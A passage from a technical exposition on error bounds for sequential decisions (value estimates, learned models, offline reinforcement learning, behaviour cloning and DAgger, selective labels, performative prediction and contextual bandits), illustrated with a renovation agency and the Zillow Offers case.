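The 2γε is the error at the best option plus the error at the chosen one, as in a single choice between several options. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the agency may incur this loss every year. Suppose that after all costs a house earns 0.50 in any year when the agency replaces its old boiler or the boiler is already new, and 0.321 in a year when the agency repairs the old one. Replacing is better, and at γ = 0.9 the true value is 5 with either boiler. But if the agency estimates 5.1 for a house with an old boiler and 4.9 for one with a new boiler, repairing scores 0.321 + 0.9 × 5.1 = 4.911 and replacing scores 0.50 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 4.910. The agency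 therefore repairs the boiler, and it does so again every year because the house is always in the same state. It loses 0.179 a year, for a discounted total of 1.79, and the bound is 1.8.

In this example the estimates are off by 1 percent of the value range, and the loss is almost 18 percent of that range. At γ = 0.99, the same relative error gives a bound of 198 percent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this figure pessimistic but finite. But with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100 percent of the range, so the bound is vacuous. To guarantee a loss of at most 18 percent at γ = 0.99, the agency would need estimates within 0.09 percent of the range in every state.

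The agency can't measure ε directly because it does not know V*, but Singh and Yee point to a substitute it can compute. For each state, the agency finds the highest sum of reward and discounted estimated value over all actions, and compares it with the state's own estimated value. If the two differ by at most Δ in every state, then ε is at most Δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, a Δ of 0.01 gives an ε of at most 0.1 and again a loss of at most 1.8. If the agency estimates the value of each action directly, without knowing the rewards or transition probabilities, the bound on the loss is 2ε/(1 − γ).

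*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves that the bound also holds, with the same constant, when certain risk measures replace the average over next states. This matters for an agency that wants to give extra weight to bad outcomes, such as a household defaulting on its loan.

A small loss in discounted reward can still mean complete failure at the task. If the only reward is 1 for finishing a renovation that takes 50 steps, its discounted value at γ = 0.9 is about 0.005, so a policy that never finishes loses only that much. Singh and Yee therefore advise choosing rewards and discount factors so that failure produces a large loss.

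### Errors in a learned model of the environment

An agency that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from its records and plan with the estimates. The *simulation lemma* limits the resulting error. Suppose the estimated rewards are off by at most ε_R in every state. Suppose also that the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to at most ε_T, whatever the state and policy. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, the value of any policy in the learned model then differs from its true value by at most

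ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 to analyse an algorithm that explores an unknown environment. Their version limits the error in each transition probability separately. The required number of visits to each state grows as the fourth power of NTG/ε, where N is the number of states, G the largest possible return and ε the permitted error in value.

The factor (1 − γ)² makes the bound large when the horizon is long. If the model puts 1 percent of the probability on the wrong next states, ε_T is 0.02. With exact rewards, the bound is 9 percent of the value range at γ = 0.9 and 99 percent at γ = 0.99.

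Lobel and Parr found that the usual proof overstates how errors accumulate. It lets the model misplace another 1 percent of the total probability at every step, which after 100 steps adds up to all of it. But a path that has already gone wrong can't go wrong again. At least 99 percent of the overlap between the true and predicted distributions survives each step, so after 100 steps the overlap is still at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. This gives the bound

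1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)),

which is 8.3 percent of the range at γ = 0.9 and 50 percent at γ = 0.99. No smaller bound is possible. If a state earns 1 forever but the model predicts a 1 percent chance each step of dropping permanently to 0, the error equals the bound.

The agency would choose the policy with the highest value predicted by the model, and this choice can double the error. The chosen policy's predicted value is at least as high as that of the truly optimal policy, so its true value falls short of the optimum by at most the sum of the errors in the two predictions. At γ = 0.99, this bound is 99.5 percent of the range, which is hardly better than no guarantee.

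The actual error may be much smaller. Jamieson, in lecture slides on statistical reinforcement learning, gives the lemma as an exact identity. Let P and P̂ be the true and estimated transition probabilities, P̂^π the estimated probabilities under policy π, and Q^π and Q̂^π the true and estimated values of each action followed by π. If the rewards are known,

Q^π − Q̂^π = γ (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V^π.

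The product (P − P̂)V^π is the error in the predicted average value of the next state, and the inverse matrix adds up these errors along the paths that the policy takes in the model. Assigning probability to the wrong next state adds nothing to the error if that state has the same value as the right one.

### From average error to error along the way

The bounds for value estimates and learned models assume small errors in every state, but regression controls only average error. Even if the mean squared error of the agency's value estimates were guaranteed to be at most 0.0155 of the squared range, the estimates could be wrong by the whole range in states that make up 1.55 percent of the data. A sequence of decisions can lead to those states, just as picking the highest score can select a faulty record, and can remain in them, as with the old boiler.

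The *concentrability coefficient* C is the largest ratio, over all policies, time steps, states and actions, of the density of a state and action under the policy to their density in the data. By the density-ratio inequality for a single choice, the mean squared error under any policy at any step is at most C times the mean squared error on the data. Rémi Munos introduced the coefficient in 2003, and he and Csaba Szepesvári used it in an influential analysis in 2008.

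Their analysis concerns methods that estimate values by repeated regression. In one version, *fitted Q-iteration*, the agency starts with an estimate of zero for every state and action. In each round, it computes for every record the reward plus γ times the highest current estimate in the next state. It then fits a regression model to these numbers, and the predictions become the new estimates. Suppose the root mean squared excess error on the data is at most η in every round. Under any policy, it is then at most √C·η. Errors from earlier rounds carry over, multiplied by γ each time, so their total is at most √C·η/(1 − γ) after many rounds. Acting greedily on the final estimates multiplies this by at most 2/(1 − γ), for a loss of at most

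2√C·η / (1 − γ)².

The bound is 40 percent of the value range when γ = 0.9, C = 4 and η is 0.1 percent of the range. If values are scaled from 0 to 1, this η corresponds to a mean squared excess error of one millionth. A mean squared excess error of 0.0155 would give a bound of 25 times the range, even with C = 1.

C can also be very large. Suppose the agency chose between two measures at random each year in the past, and the state includes every measure taken so far. After ten years there are 1,024 possible histories. A policy can produce any one of them with certainty, so C is at least 1,024.

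A small η also requires more of the hypothesis class than ordinary regression does. The class must contain V*, or the corresponding action values, a condition called *realizability*. It must also contain, at least approximately, the correct target for every round, which depends on the previous estimate. This second condition is called *completeness*. In ordinary regression, adding functions to a class can only bring its best member closer to f*. But adding a single function can break completeness, because that function's own target may lie outside the class. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) notes that a richer class may therefore violate the assumption more severely.

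### When good coverage and a correct class are not enough

In 2019, Jinglin Chen and Nan Jiang conjectured that a small C and a class containing the correct values are not enough for efficient learning from fixed records. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

A version of their example fits the agency. It can install standard insulation, which saves 0.375, or refer the house to a scheme that assigns one of its contractors at random. A scheme contractor's work saves 1 with probability α and otherwise nothing. Contractors outside the scheme use a new material with probability β, and otherwise their work saves nothing. The records include jobs by all contractors, but do not show who belongs to the scheme or how much the new material saves. There are two possibilities:

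- Half of the contractors belong to the scheme, α is 1/4 and β is 3/4. Standard insulation is the better choice.
- A quarter of the contractors belong to the scheme, α and β are both 1/2, and the scheme is the better choice.

In both cases, one eighth of the recorded jobs save 1, three eighths use the new material and half save nothing. The agency can distinguish the cases only if the same contractor appears more than once. A contractor whose first job saved 1 will do so again with probability 1/4 in one case and 1/2 in the other. With a million contractors and a few hundred records, probably no contractor appears twice.

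The regression problem is as easy as possible. The new material saves 1/3 in one case and 1 in the other, which makes every contractor's average saving equal to α. Each case needs only one value function, and the class contains just these two. Coverage is also good, since C is at most 16 because neither of the agency's options ever leads to the new material. Yet Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the number of records needed to avoid losing a fixed share of the value range grows at least as fast as the cube root of the number of states.

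The difficulty comes from records of situations the agency can never reach. If the records covered only scheme contractors, the share of jobs that save 1 would be α, and a few dozen jobs would give a fair estimate. A weaker form of the problem remains even if all the records come from policies that someone has followed. The number of records needed then grows either with a power of the number of states, or exponentially with C or the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ).

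Learning becomes possible again with more assumptions, such as completeness. Another is deterministic transitions, which would make a single job enough to show what a contractor always does. A third is a stronger coverage condition by Tengyang Xie and Jiang, which requires that no transition makes any next state more than C times as likely as it is in the data. The example fails this condition. The scheme may assign a particular contractor with a probability of only a few in a million, but that contractor's work leads to a saving of 1 with probability α. The condition therefore concerns coverage of what could follow from every conceivable state, including states that the agency cannot reach. An agency that could try the scheme on a few houses would not need any of these assumptions.

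### Imitating an expert

The agency could avoid estimating values by copying an experienced surveyor. *Behaviour cloning* treats this as ordinary prediction: the input is the state of a house and the outcome is the surveyor's choice. Suppose the learned policy disagrees with the surveyor in a share ε of the states that the surveyor encounters, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that over T steps the policy's total cost exceeds the surveyor's by at most

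T²ε.

The policy makes a mistake somewhere in the sequence with probability at most Tε. After its first mistake, it may reach states that the surveyor never encountered, where nothing limits its error, and the rest of the sequence can add up to T to the total cost. This gives a bound of T²ε on the expected total cost. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100, the highest total cost possible. The true cost can also be high. If every mistake is irreversible and the policy errs with probability 0.01 at each step, an average of 37 of the 100 steps will be wrong.

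Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how to reduce the bound by asking the expert for corrections. Their method, DAgger, first trains a policy on the expert's choices. It then runs the policy, has the expert choose an action in each state the policy reaches, adds these choices to the data and trains again. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the policy's mistakes lead to.

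If the policy disagrees with the expert in a share ε of the states that *the policy* encounters, and one wrong action followed by expert choices adds at most u to the total cost, the extra cost is at most

uTε.

To prove this, let the policy act for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Increasing t by one changes who acts at a single step, which adds at most u if the policy and the expert disagree there, and nothing otherwise. Adding up all T changes gives the bound. For ε = 0.01, T = 100 and u = 1, the bound is 1 instead of 100.

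The improvement depends on whether the expert can recover from the policy's mistakes. If the surveyor can correct a mistake within a few years, u is a small constant, but if the policy has demolished a wall that held up the roof, u can be as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. The two values of ε can also differ. A policy may be right in 99 percent of the surveyor's states but far fewer of its own, and if no policy in the class can handle both kinds of state, corrections will not bring the error down to 0.01. Ross and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee a small error either, because it compares DAgger with the best policy in the class on the collected data.

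### Imitation without a horizon penalty

In 2024, theorists found that plain behaviour cloning often has a much better guarantee than T²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the *log loss*, which favours policies that assign a high probability to the expert's actions. For a deterministic expert and a class of k policies that contains the expert, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ the policy learned from n complete sequences loses at most

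8R ln(2k/δ) / n,

where R is the largest possible total reward. The horizon does not appear in this formula.

The simplest case, in which every policy in the class is deterministic, shows why. Suppose a policy departs from the expert at some point in a share p of all sequences. It agrees with the expert on all n recorded sequences with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, p is at most ln(k/δ)/n for every policy that agrees on all of them. For the 20-bit class, 2,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.0084. Until the policy departs from the expert, both encounter the same states, so p is the same whether the policy or the expert is acting. The expected loss is therefore at most pR. If 100 steps each earn up to 1, R is 100 and the bound is 0.84. The T²ε bound would be 84 if 0.0084 were used as the error rate per step.

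Ross and Bagnell's bound remains correct when only a policy's error rate per step is known. In sequences of 100 steps, an error rate of 0.0084 per step allows one mistake in each of up to 84 percent of sequences. But mistakes in so many sequences would have shown up in the data, since each complete sequence compares the policy with the expert at all 100 steps.

The result has three main conditions:

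- The class contains the expert's policy.
- The total reward R does not grow with the horizon. If each step can earn up to 1, the loss grows in proportion to T, as it does with DAgger.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. If it has separate parameters for each year, ln k grows with T, and the loss can again grow as T².

Under these conditions, corrections from the expert cannot improve the rate in general. Foster, Block and Misra constructed a problem with two states and two actions in which any method, with or without corrections, loses on the order of T/n. Corrections can still help when each step has its own parameters. If the expert chooses partly at random, the loss shrinks only as 1/√n in general, and the number of sequences needed can grow as T² when the reward at each step can be as high as 1.

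In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster, Block and Misra found that normalised loss stayed level or fell slightly as the horizon grew. Their results for language generation were less clear. Their main theorem does not cover the case where the class does not contain the expert, which is common in practice. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies interactive methods for that case and uses additional offline data to reduce the expert data needed.

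### Actions on a continuous scale

A learned policy can exactly match a surveyor who chooses from a list of measures, but it will almost never predict the exact temperature that a heating engineer sets. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that this difference can turn a mild horizon penalty into an exponential one.

From n noiseless samples, a learner can estimate any function with a slope of at most 1 on the interval from 0 to 1 with an error of order 1/n, but in the worst case it will match the function exactly with probability zero. The guarantees by Ross and Bagnell and by Foster, Block and Misra differ from the exponential result because they assume that the learner agrees with the expert exactly in most cases. When this assumption holds, most sequences contain no deviation. Otherwise, every sequence contains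 small deviations from the start, and how much these harm performance depends on whether the environment and the policy together shrink or enlarge them. Rounding the actions to a grid does not help, because the rounding errors can grow as well.

Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the environment is *stable*, meaning that the effects of any disturbance die out exponentially, both without control and under the expert's control. A learner can achieve a small error ε on the expert's states. Yet for any method that returns a sufficiently simple policy, there is a problem in which its extra cost over H steps is at least of order

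1.05^H × ε,

up to a fixed limit. Over 100 steps, the factor is 131, and over 200 steps it is more than 17,000. "Simple" means that actions depend smoothly on the current state alone, and that any random noise in them has the same distribution in every state.

The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own expert. Each expert's policy is stable in its own environment but unstable in the other, and the demonstrations are not enough to tell which environment is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would imitate neither expert. Any simple policy that imitates well is therefore unstable in at least one environment, where its small errors grow at every step. If the environment were known, the learner could avoid this by considering only policies that are stable there. If a learned policy is stable, its extra cost is at most a constant times its error on the expert's states.

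This is a worst case. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster, Block and Misra also had continuous actions, and its loss did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth if the expert's demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path. But they also show that if the environment is unstable without control, no method that learns only from the expert's ordinary demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in general.

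*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics prevent this growth of errors. One is *action chunking*, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without checking the state in between. In an environment that is stable without control, this gives small deviations time to die out before the policy reacts to them. For instance, a heating controller that sets the next eight hours at once cannot enlarge its own small errors by reacting to them every hour.

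If the environment is not stable without control, chunking is not enough. The remedy is to add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations and record the expert's corrections. This works if the environment is stable under the expert's control. Unlike DAgger, it does not require running the learned policy or going back to the expert after each round of training. On a simulated running robot, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues found that adding enough noise worked about as well as methods with repeated corrections. On a simulated humanoid, the methods with repeated corrections sometimes did worse, partly because the early policies performed so badly that they reached unhelpful states.

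## When decisions change which outcomes are seen

The regret bounds for single choices depend on the houses in the agency's records resembling the houses awaiting a decision. Acting on the model can make the two groups differ. New records cover only the houses the agency chose, people on the other side of a deal may have information the model lacks, and a household told its predicted saving may change how it heats.

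### Mistakes that the agency never discovers

Suppose the agency has insulated only five houses with solid walls. Insulating such a house saves 0.40 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.20, so the average of five falls below 0.30 about 13 percent of the time. If these five average 0.25 and the model predicts that figure, the agency stops insulating solid-walled houses, because the work costs 0.30. It then collects no records that could correct the prediction and forgoes an average net saving of 0.10 on every such house for as long as it uses the model.

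An overestimate doesn't last as long. If a type of house truly saves 0.20 but five houses of that type average 0.35, the agency keeps insulating them, and the new records lower the prediction until it falls below 0.30. The errors that remain are therefore mostly underestimates, whereas the optimizer's curse consists of overestimates.

A held-out test doesn't reveal the mistake if the agency draws the test houses from those it insulated while using the model. None of them has solid walls, so the error on them can be 0.010 or lower. The density-ratio inequality doesn't help either, because it doesn't cover choices missing from the records.

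### Selective labels

The people who made past decisions may have relied on facts that nobody recorded. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether defendants fail to return only if the judge releases them, so the known outcomes don't come from a random sample of defendants. Lenders have the same problem because they see repayments only on the loans they approved.

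Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. A judge talks to them and releases 60, of whom 6 fail to return to court. Of the 40 kept in jail, 20 would have failed to return. A model fitted to the released defendants predicts a 10 percent risk for anyone with this record, and the rate in a held-out sample of released defendants matches that prediction. But if the court released all 100 because of the model, 26 would fail to return. Fitting the model to more cases from the same judge would still give an estimate of about 10 percent.

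Differences between judges can help if cases are assigned to them at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 percent of defendants and a strict one 60 percent. An analyst can use the model to rank the people the lenient judge released, remove the riskiest third, and compare failures among the rest with failures among the people the strict judge released. Each group is then 60 percent of its judge's defendants, the two judges' defendants are similar, and the outcomes are known because everyone in both groups was released.

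This comparison provides no information about defendants whom every judge jails. For such cases, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2018) proposes using the experts' agreement, by adding cases that experts consistently decide the same way to the training data. The paper recommends this when the consistency is believed to come from expertise. If it comes from a shared prejudice, the model would learn the prejudice.

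Even if options were assigned at random, each case would show the outcome of only one option. Tan and Frazier (2024), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Black-Box Predict-then-Optimize*, point out that most work on training for the decision assumes that the outcomes of all options are seen. An advertiser knows whether a visitor clicked on the advertisement it showed, but not whether the visitor would have clicked on another one, so it can't compute the SPO loss, which requires knowing the best choice in hindsight.

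Squared error is available, but Tan and Frazier show that minimizing it can lead a model to fit variation that doesn't matter for the decision. Suppose large houses save more than small ones under every measure. This difference doesn't affect which measure is best for a given house, but it adds a lot of variation in savings. A model with limited flexibility may use it to predict the effect of size and miss the smaller differences between measures.

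Tan and Frazier's alternative matches similar cases that received different options. If one house saved 0.50 with new wall insulation and a similar house saved 0.35 with a heat pump, the loss for the pair is close to 0.15 when the model ranks the heat pump higher for such houses, and close to zero otherwise. The loss changes smoothly between these two values so that training can follow its slope. Tan and Frazier prove that, with exactly paired data, regret approaches the lowest in the class as the amount of data grows. In their experiments on news recommendation and personalised healthcare, the method beat training on squared error.

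### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, publishes price estimates called Zestimates. In 2018 it also began buying homes, making light repairs and reselling them, through a business called Zillow Offers. Zillow (2021) announced in February that the Zestimate would serve as its initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. It reported that the Zestimate had a nationwide median error of 1.9 percent for homes on the market. According to Claims Journal (2021), over 500,000 properties were eligible. When an owner accepted an offer, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information about the home, then paid cash.

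Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, gave median errors of 2.65 percent for listed homes and 7.26 percent for homes not on the market. The larger figure is probably more relevant to an owner who sells directly to Zillow without listing the home. Zillow sold its homes for an average of $387,600 that year, and 7.26 percent of that is about $28,000. Half of the errors are larger than the median, which puts no limit on how large they can be.

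Offers depended on people as well as the algorithm. A 2024 court order, reprinted in Zillow's *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, summarises the allegations of investors who sued the company. By their account, Zillow originally combined the algorithm's price with the judgement of pricing analysts. It then started "Project Ketchup" to catch up with its competitors. Purchasing managers raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7 percent, and purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) describes the same allegation as being about manual adjustments meant to make the algorithms more accurate.

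On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million in the third quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. According to the annual report, the write-down for the whole year was $407.9 million, and the segment that included Zillow Offers lost $881.5 million before tax.

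Zillow's own explanation was that prices had become too hard to forecast. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors on a call that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible" (Inman, 2021). On the same call, Zillow compared its results with a target of staying within 2 percentage points of breaking even. Results had gone from 5.76 points above break-even to an expected 5 to 7 points below (Zillow, 2021). In its annual report, Zillow also blamed limited capacity, the pandemic, and shortages of labour and supplies.

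This explanation concerns errors that many homes share. The market did turn quickly, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021). For homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, annual growth in the number of sales fell from 48 percent in May 2021 to about 3 percent. A bound that treats homes as independent draws does not account for such a turn, because even ten thousand sales from one summer give only one observation of market conditions.

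Outside accounts put more weight on *adverse selection*, in which owners are more likely to accept offers that are too high. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) described the problem almost a year before Zillow Offers closed. A company that makes quick offers has less time to value a home accurately, and owners know things it doesn't. Amit Seru, one of the paper's authors, gives local noise and neighbours' neglected lawns as examples of what a pricing model can miss (Kiger, *Flip Flop*, 2021). *iBuyer vs Agent* (Zhang, Lu and Gui) adds that instant buyers rely on information from the seller.

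Suppose a company's offers are 5 percent too high for half of all homes and 5 percent too low for the other half, so the average error is zero. Owners accept 60 percent of the high offers but only 20 percent of the low ones, because an owner with a low offer can usually do better by listing the home. For every 100 offers, the company buys 30 homes for too much and 10 for too little. It overpays by an average of 2.5 percent, or about $9,700 on a home worth $387,600, which is a serious loss for a business that resells at a small margin.

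In this example, overpriced homes make up half of the offers but three quarters of the purchases, so their density ratio is 1.5. If owners accept a share s of all offers, the ratio can be as high as 1/s, or 50 when they accept one offer in 50. The agency can keep its own density ratios low by choosing less selectively, but here the owners choose, and the agency cannot learn how they will choose by testing the model on all homes.

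It is unclear how much of Zillow's loss came from adverse selection. Lichtendahl and Boatright (2022) call it one possible reason in their business-school teaching case, *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*. Seru also blames Zillow for buying unusual homes that were hard to value, and for bidding above its own model's estimates for ordinary ones. If managers did add 7 percent, this would have cost about $27,000 on a $387,600 home even with a perfect model. The later sale prices of homes whose owners turned Zillow down would help distinguish the explanations. Those homes should also have sold for less than Zillow offered if a falling market caused the loss, but for more if adverse selection did.

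The lawsuit is unlikely to answer the question, because it concerns what Zillow told investors and no trial has tested the allegations. On 5 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won’t hear Zillow’s bid to escape investor class action*). Later that month, the company agreed to pay $212.5 million in a settlement that still needs court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

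### Predictions that change the outcome

A prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the agency sends each household its predicted saving, and households that expect to save a lot turn up the heating. For one type of house, a prediction of θ leads to an average saving of 0.60 − 0.5θ. If the agency first predicts 0.60, these houses save 0.30. It refits the model and predicts 0.30, and they save 0.45. With further refitting, the predictions move to 0.45, 0.375 and 0.413 and eventually settle at 0.40, where the average saving equals the prediction.

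Perdomo and colleagues gave this situation a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases z that results from using that model. The *performative risk* is the expected loss on the cases that the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ ℓ(z; θ) ].

A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it has the lowest expected loss on the distribution it produces, so refitting it on new data would leave it unchanged.

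The agency's procedure, which refits the model on the data that the last model produced, is *repeated risk minimization*. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states the theorem, it converges to a unique stable point if

ε < μ/β.

Here ε is the *sensitivity*, meaning that a change in θ moves the distribution by at most ε times as much. The loss must have an upward curvature of at least μ in θ, and its slope in θ must change by at most β times any change in the data or in θ. Refitting then moves the model by at most β/μ times the shift in the data. Each change in the model is therefore at most εβ/μ times the one before, and the changes shrink to zero if this factor is below 1. If any of the three conditions fails, convergence is not guaranteed.

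For squared loss, μ and β are both 2 in the agency's example, so the condition is ε < 1, which the sensitivity of 0.5 met. If households reacted more strongly, with an average saving of 0.88 − 1.2θ, the stable prediction would still be 0.40, but the agency would not find it by refitting. Starting from 0.45, its next predictions would be 0.34, 0.47 and 0.31, each further from 0.40 than the last.

Convergence is easier when only some of the data respond to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that if at least a share α of the distribution is unaffected, the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/μ. If a quarter of households never read the agency's letter, the factor drops from 1.2 to 0.9 and the predictions converge. If the unaffected part changes for other reasons, such as a cold winter, the stable point moves too. Using older data can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved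 Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that methods that train on earlier rounds as well as the latest converge under a weaker condition. In the agency's example with a sensitivity of 1.2, fitting the model to the last two rounds together makes the predictions settle at 0.40.

An ordinary error bound is still somewhat useful near a stable point. Suppose the agency has bounded a new model's squared error by 0.0155 on data collected while the old model was in use. The new predictions differ from the old by at most 0.02, and each household's saving changes by at most half of that. The root mean squared error then rises by at most 0.01, so the new model's squared error in use is at most (√0.0155 + 0.01)², or about 0.018.

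A stable model can still be a bad one. Suppose the agency staffs an advice line to match its forecast θ of demand, on a scale from 0 to 1. The line costs θ²/2 and brings a benefit of θ times the actual demand. Households call more when they get through quickly, and actual demand is 0.8θ. If the agency forecasts 1, demand is 0.8. The next forecast is then 0.8, and demand falls to 0.64. With repeated refitting, the forecast approaches zero, where the agency employs no staff. A forecast of zero is exactly right, but it gives a net benefit of zero, the lowest possible, while full staffing gives 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

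*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that this can happen whenever ε lies between μ/(2β) and μ/β, a range in which refitting converges. The unique stable point can then have the *highest* performative risk, by an arbitrarily large margin. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that if the loss has slope at most M in the data z, stable and optimal models are at most 2Mε/μ apart. For the advice line this bound is 1.6, which is vacuous on a scale from 0 to 1.

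### Learning by deliberate exploration

An agency can avoid the undetected mistake about solid walls by sometimes choosing an option that looks worse. Theorists study this as a *contextual bandit* problem. In each of T rounds, the agency sees a house, picks one of K options and observes only that option's outcome. Its choice doesn't affect which houses come later, unlike when it plans renovations over several years.

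A simple method picks an option at random for a fixed share of houses and the best-looking one for the rest. It tries a hopeless option as often as one that is almost the best. *Inverse gap weighting* instead tries options less often the worse they look. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Abe and Long. If â is the option with the highest predicted value f̂(â), every other option a gets the probability

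p(a) = 1 / ( K + γ(f̂(â) − f̂(a)) ),

and â gets what is left. The number γ controls how strongly the rule favours the best-looking option.

Suppose the predicted gains after costs are 0.50 for wall insulation, 0.45 for roof insulation and 0.20 for new windows, and γ is 40. The roof's predicted gain is 0.05 below the best. Multiplying by 40 gives 2, and adding 3, the number of options, gives 5, so the roof is chosen with probability 1/5. The windows are 0.30 below the best, so the same steps give 12, then 15, and a probability of 1/15. The walls get the remaining 11/15.

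| Measure | Predicted gain | γ = 0 | γ = 40 | γ = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 0.50 | 0.333 | 0.733 | 0.948 |
| Roof | 0.45 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.043 |
| Windows | 0.20 | 0.333 | 0.067 | 0.008 |

If the predictions are right, exploration at γ = 40 loses an average of 0.2 × 0.05 for the roof and 0.067 × 0.30 for the windows, a total of 0.03 per house. The average loss from each inferior option is below 1/γ, because the probability of choosing it falls as the gap grows.

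Now suppose the windows would really gain 0.60, so the model's prediction is 0.40 too low. An agency that always picks the walls loses 0.10 per house and never records an error. With inverse gap weighting, it installs windows in one house in 15, and the average squared error in its records is 0.40²/15, or about 0.011. A regression method can detect this error and correct it.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes by Foster and Rakhlin, presents this link between regret and recorded error as the central property of the rule. With the constants from their earlier paper, *Beyond UCB* (2020), it is

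expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × E_p[(f̂(a) − f*(a))²],

where f*(a) is the true average gain and the average is over the options that the rule picks. In the example with windows, the right side is 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26, and the actual regret is 0.10. If the average squared error is at most 0.0155, a γ of about 40 gives the lowest bound, 0.30. That equals the bound for three tariffs, but the tariff bound required an error guarantee for every option on every household. Here the agency needs one only for the options it actually picks.

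Those picks depend on the model, which changes as the data arrive. Foster and Rakhlin therefore assume a regression method that makes its predictions one case at a time. Let Reg(T) be the most by which its total squared loss over T rounds can exceed that of the best function in the class. If the class contains f*, the noise cancels on average, and the total expected squared distance between the predictions and f* is at most Reg(T). Adding up the inequality over all rounds and choosing the best γ gives

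total regret ≤ √( 2KT × Reg(T) ).

For a finite class of k functions, a standard weighted-averaging method achieves a Reg(T) of 2 ln k. With three options and the 20-bit class, the bound on regret per house is 0.29 after 2,000 houses (γ near 40) and 0.029 after 200,000 (γ near 400). The bound shrinks as 1/√T, and no method can improve on that rate in general.

Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, achieve the same rate with ordinary regression on stored records, the kind PAC bounds cover. Their method needs only on the order of ln T fits. For instance, an agency that refits whenever its records double fits about 11 models over 2,000 houses and 18 over 200,000. Fitting on old records brings back the problem of density ratios, because the new model may rank highly an option that the agency rarely chose under the old one. But inverse gap weighting limits the ratio for any option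 to K plus γ times its old predicted gap, so the ratio stays small for options that looked nearly best. Simchi-Levi and Xu need the cases to come from one fixed distribution, whereas Foster and Rakhlin allow them to arrive in any order.

Both results assume that the class contains f*. If the best function in the class can be off by as much as 0.05, Foster and Rakhlin's bound grows by up to 0.05 × √(2K) per round. With three options, this is up to 0.12 per house, and more data do not reduce it.

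Exploration can harm the people involved. A lender can approve a few small loans that its model would refuse, but a court that explored would have to release some defendants it believes are dangerous, or jail some it believes are safe.

A company that buys homes could use the same method against adverse selection. It would treat offers of 95, 98 and 101 percent of its estimate as three options and its profit as the outcome, counted as zero if the owner refuses. The average profit of each offer then includes the effect of how owners respond to it. This would work only while the market is steady, because the company learns its profit only when it resells the home, and by then it may have bought thousands more at the same prices.

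## Guarantees designed for decisions: lower bounds, intervals and calibration

Exploration costs money and can harm people, so many decisions have to be based on existing records. If a bound on average error is too weak for such a decision, the same records may support a different guarantee that more directly limits the harm from the decision.

### Choosing by the lower bound

Suppose the agency compares 20 measures. For each measure a, it has a predicted average saving f̂(a) and a width w(a), and with probability at least 0.95 every true average f*(a) is within w(a) of its prediction. The agency then picks the measure with the highest *lower bound*, f̂(a) − w(a), instead of the highest prediction. If it picks b and the best measure is a*, then

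f*(b) ≥ f̂(b) − w(b) ≥ f̂(a*) − w(a*) ≥ f*(a*) − 2w(a*).

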